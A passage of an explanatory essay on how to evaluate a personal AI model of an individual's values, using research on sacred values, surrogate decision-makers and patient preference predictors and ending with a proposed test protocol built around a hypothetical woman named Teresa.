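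Teresa gives up nothing by answering this way, however, and the answer makes her look like a caring sister. Earp and colleagues point out that people planning their future medical care can feel pressure to emphasise family or religion and to play down personal freedom. Teresa might give Dan the highest weight and not mention how much she minds having dropped her accountancy course.

### Choices with a real cost

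Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, offered people money to contradict what they had said about themselves. Forty-three adults chose between the statements in 62 pairs. Some pairs were trivial, such as preferring Coke or Pepsi, and others concerned belief in God or willingness to kill an innocent person. The participants then learned that they could sell each answer by naming a price from $1 to $100, or refuse to sell it. If a roll of two dice beat the price, they earned the amount rolled and had to sign a document containing the opposite statement. Participants did best to name the lowest amount they would accept, because a higher price could lose them a sale they wanted and a lower one could commit them to a sale they would regret.

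On average, people put 58.6 per cent of their answers up for sale, ranging from 8 to 100 per cent. When 28 of them chose between the statements again 6 to 14 months later, they repeated 96.4 per cent of the answers they had refused to sell and were less consistent about the rest. This is good evidence that the answers people refuse to sell reflect lasting attitudes.

People also sold more often than they had said they would when the money was hypothetical. The hypothetical question was about really giving up a belief or changing their behaviour, whereas the sale required only a signature, so the difference doesn't show that they had exaggerated their principles. The stakes were also tiny. Each person was paid the average over all the items, so a $50 sale added about 81 cents. Berns and colleagues argue that raising the $100 limit would have made little difference, because few people named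 prices near it, but their results don't show what people would have done for $15,000.

It would be unethical to pay Teresa to put Dan in a home, but a tester could offer her $200 to work on a Saturday at the time she usually takes him swimming, and actually pay her if she accepts. The tester can also use sacrifices she has already made, such as refusing two jobs, as long as nobody has told the model about them. Both kinds of evidence have other possible explanations. She may have refused the jobs because she dislikes moving, and turning down $200 is a bigger sacrifice for someone who is short of money.

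### Conflicts between two values

It is the night before payday, 600 people's wages depend on Teresa finishing the payroll, and Dan has a fever. She cares about Dan and the 600 people, so a model can't predict whether she will finish the payroll or look after Dan just by knowing that benevolence is her top value.

Researchers often study such trade-offs with a discrete choice experiment. People choose many times between two options that differ in several ways, and the researchers infer how much weight each feature had. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026) used this method with GPT-4 and 50 synthetic patients, whose answers the researchers generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient answered 48 questions about treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of surviving long-term, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 correctly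 predicted 70.5 per cent of the answers it had not seen. With five sample answers, its accuracy was 53 per cent, barely better than chance. Ten raised it to 64 per cent, and further examples soon stopped helping. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026) notes that results of around 70 per cent came from data in which preferences were similar, so it remains unclear whether a model can predict the choices of people who want different things.

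The results for real individuals are less encouraging. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's moral decisions about kidney patients and asked them to predict that person's other decisions. The examples hardly improved the predictions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent when people could also be undecided, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use. Newer language models may do better, but a tester should fit a simple statistical model to some of Teresa's choices and check whether her twin predicts the rest more accurately.

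People may also reject the dilemma. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being president and having to cut one of two government programmes. When both programmes protected something that participants had said they would not trade away, participants said 23 per cent of the time that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12 per cent for other pairs. Teresa might well say that she would take her laptop to Dan's bedside. If that is possible, it is a good answer and the model should predict it. To learn which she would put first, the tester has to rule out that answer in the question.

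### What she would refuse at any price

People may refuse to trade some things at any price. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with money is wrong. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) studies values that people say they won't trade for anything, and suggests that these express absolute rules about actions rather than about consequences. That difference matters for predicting what Teresa would do. If she has a rule against putting Dan in a home, she might refuse to sign the admission form but accept the move if a hospital made it without asking her.

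A tester can ask whether something would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough, or unacceptable however great they were. People readily choose the second answer. In one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, 50 students chose it for 57 per cent of 13 actions, which included electing a politician who had made racist comments and cutting down an old-growth forest. In a later experiment, for half of the actions on a list, some participants had to think of a benefit that would justify the action. The share of absolute refusals fell from 48 to 34 per cent for those actions but stayed about the same for the others (46 and 47 per cent), so people didn't start looking for exceptions on their own.

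Most of the exceptions they thought of traded the protected thing for more of the same thing, such as lives for lives. Teresa would probably accept a nursing home if Dan would die without one. Her "never" would then mean "never for money", and a model that had her refuse the nursing home in an emergency would be as wrong as one that had her take the job.

Rewording a question can help identify firm refusals. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that describing an environmental choice in terms of gains or losses changed the decisions of people with few protected values but not of people with strong ones. However, Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept trading a sacred value for money when someone presents the trade as routine or tragic. A tester could therefore ask about Dan in two or three ways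 and count a refusal as firm only if it occurs every time.

Questions about trading away a commitment belong at the end of the test. Tetlock and colleagues predicted that merely considering a forbidden trade makes people feel tainted, and found that people then tried to reaffirm their values. If the tester starts by asking what salary would make Teresa break her promise, she may express more loyalty than usual in the answers that follow.

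Breaking a rule doesn't prove that someone never held it. Baron and Leshner assume that people violate their protected values, and say that those people may regret the action rather than revise the value. A model of Teresa should predict both the lapse and her regret.

### Would she stand by the answer?

Baron and Leshner describe values as judgments that people endorse on reflection. That suggests a more direct test, in which Teresa reads the model's answer and its reasons, thinks about them for a day or two, and says whether she stands by them.

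But people readily accept vague and flattering descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Suppose the model writes that Teresa would refuse the job because she keeps her promises. The tester should also write an equally flattering opposite, for example that she would take the job because she is practical enough to see that Dan needs the money. Teresa then reads both without knowing which came from the model. If she endorses nine of the model's ten answers but also eight of the ten opposites, her nine endorsements are weak evidence that the model captures her.

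Reflection can also change the opinion it is supposed to measure, as it did for the people who had to think of exceptions. Teresa may adopt a reason because the model put it well. The tester can check for this by having her reflect on half of the questions without seeing the model's answers. If she changes her mind on 10 per cent of those questions and on 30 per cent of the others, always towards the model's answer, much of her agreement comes from persuasion.

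A model can mention a value without giving it any weight, so its reasons need a separate check. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested language models that gave medical advice to patients who had stated what they cared about. The models acknowledged the patients' values every time but changed their recommendations only modestly. A small change is sometimes right, because one treatment may be far better medically whatever the patient wants. To check whether a commitment affects the model's decision, the tester can change one fact in Teresa's data, such as removing her promise about Dan, and see whether the model still refuses the job.

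### Patients who can't be asked

If a stroke leaves Teresa unconscious, nobody can ask her whether she endorses a prediction. Doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have. Researchers have tested for decades how well surrogates do this. They ask patients who can still speak for themselves which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and ask their surrogates to predict the answers.

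*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed these studies. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), there were 16, with 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers, and over 90 per cent of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to keep the patient alive. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates chosen by patients did no better than legally assigned relatives, and that having discussed the patient's wishes made no significant difference.

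Newer figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reviews studies in which surrogates' median accuracy was 71 per cent, with results ranging from 33 to 100. One of those studies, from 1994, found that surrogates were much more accurate when they had discussed the patient's preferences. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, cites research in which planning for future care didn't predict how well people knew their partners' wishes.

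These averages have the same defect as Model A's 86.5 per cent. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports 76.5 per cent overall agreement among 200 pairs. Its results for two of the decisions show that the surrogates knew little about patients with unusual wishes.

| | Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | Clot removal or the drug |
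|---|---|---|
| Surrogates' accuracy | 96% | 87% |
| Always predicting the patients' usual choice | 97.5% | 90.5% |
| Patients with the unusual preference | 5 | 19 |
| Of these, how many the surrogate identified | 1 | 2 |

The study also calculated kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.18 for the first decision and no higher for any other.

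Even a perfect record of someone's past wishes would leave some uncertainty. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways.

### A predictor for one patient

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from surveys of people with similar characteristics. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a version for one person, the P4. It would be a language model fine-tuned on material such as the patient's emails, health records, questionnaire answers and choices in trade-off experiments. It would predict which treatment the patient would want, estimate how strong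 and how certain that preference was, and estimate how the patient would want others to make the decision.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test so far. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographics, one used information likely to be in health records, and one used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6 per cent. This is an advance on earlier proposals, which nobody had built. But the study covers only one yes-or-no question, and overall accuracy doesn't show how often the models were right about people who gave the less common answer.

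Several philosophers object that even a correct prediction may fail to respect a patient's autonomy. Suppose a predictor is used to infer that Teresa would refuse a ventilator, based on what most women of her age and background would choose. The prediction might be right, but her own reasons played no part in it. Earp and colleagues designed the P4 partly to answer this objection, since it would use evidence about the individual. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox argue that this isn't enough, because respecting autonomy requires understanding the patient's reasoning and applying it, which depends on knowing the person. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) argues that following wishes patients deliberately put on record respects them more than following even a very accurate prediction.

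In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues say that knowing what someone wanted can help even without knowing why, and that relatives often don't know why either. They add that a P4 could point people to evidence to check, such as an email in which a man said he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. The email would be useful to them even if the program did not understand it.

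Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that where good evidence about the individual exists, doctors can use that evidence directly, and where it doesn't, a P4 has nothing to work from. This overlooks cases where the evidence exists but is scattered over ten years of messages, too many for a relative to read in an afternoon.

The autonomy objection is strongest when a prediction would override what a patient has said, and much weaker when the patient has left no statement and the alternative is a frightened relative's guess. It is also grounds for scoring the model's reasons as well as its answers. The best compromise may be for the model to draft a statement of the patient's wishes while the patient can still correct it, an idea Earp and colleagues credit to Ballantyne and Style. Teresa could read her draft this year and cross out whatever is wrong. The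 Barnum effect would still be a problem, so the draft should contain specific decisions rather than a description of her character.

### Who may set the weights?

A test of whether a model matches Teresa should use her own weights. A builder could find weights that favour its own product, and a tester who sorts the items alone will do so by what the tester admires. Asking Teresa to set the weights before anyone runs the model removes both problems, though she may still flatter herself. To check for this, the tester can calculate a second score with weights based on what she has given up for each commitment, and report whether the ranking of the models changes.

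Other people have a stronger claim when the model will help make decisions. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported using predictors, but many thought surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. They also worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor because they decided according to the patient's best interests. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictions to improve best-interest decisions too.

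Dan also has his own interests, which may be a good reason to limit what an agent can do on Teresa's behalf, but not to change its fidelity score. If Teresa would make a selfish choice, an accurate model predicts that choice. Teresa may want Dan's opinion to count for more than hers in some decisions, and the model should predict that preference like any other.

Teresa may also have no settled weights for her commitments. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version under development in Singapore that uses scenarios to learn how a person's priorities, such as comfort and independence, shift between contexts. When Teresa hasn't made up her mind, as with Dan moving out, the correct prediction is that she is undecided. A confident yes or no is wrong, even if she later settles on that answer.

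### A test for Teresa's model

The following protocol is a synthesis of these designs. Nobody has tried it as a whole, and the numbers in it are suggestions.

1. The tester states what the model is for (here, answering Teresa's email) and freezes it, so that the builder can't adjust it during the test. The builder hands over everything that went into it, and the tester avoids questions that this material already answers.

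2. Teresa lists what she would make sacrifices for. Dan, Luis and an old friend separately list what they have seen her make sacrifices for. Whatever appears on her list and on at least one of theirs counts as a commitment. The tester scores values that only she lists separately, and asks her about any that only the others list.

3. The tester writes 40 questions about habits and 40 about commitments. Some of the second group set a commitment against a habit, a sum of money or another commitment. Others look as if they involve a commitment but don't. For example, would she take a job with a Columbus firm that let her work from home? A model that has learned only that Teresa turns down Columbus will get this wrong.

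4. Teresa answers everything twice, two weeks apart, and may say that she is undecided. Questions about what she would never do come last. She then says how many wrong habit answers would be as bad as one wrong commitment answer.

5. The tester puts the same questions to the model, to the model without any personal data, to the model with Carol's interview in place of Teresa's, and to a simple statistical model fitted to 20 other choices of hers. Dan also predicts her answers. If he does much better than the model, it is missing something that a person can know about her.

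6. Teresa receives five offers of paid work at times when she would normally be with Dan, for between $50 and $500, knowing that the tester will carry out one of them at random. The model predicts her replies beforehand. It also predicts her decision on the real job in Columbus, and the tester seals that prediction until she has decided.

7. A week later, Teresa reads the model's answers to 20 of the commitment questions, mixed with equally flattering opposites, and says which she stands by. She reconsiders the other 20 without any help from the model.

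8. The tester reports habits and commitments separately, then combined under Teresa's weights, along with the weight at which the ranking of the models would change. If the model gets 32 of the 40 commitment questions right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 90 per cent, and the range is wider if many of the questions concern the same promise. The report lists every mistake about a commitment in full. If any of them concerns something that Teresa would refuse at any price, the model may draft emails on that subject but not send them.
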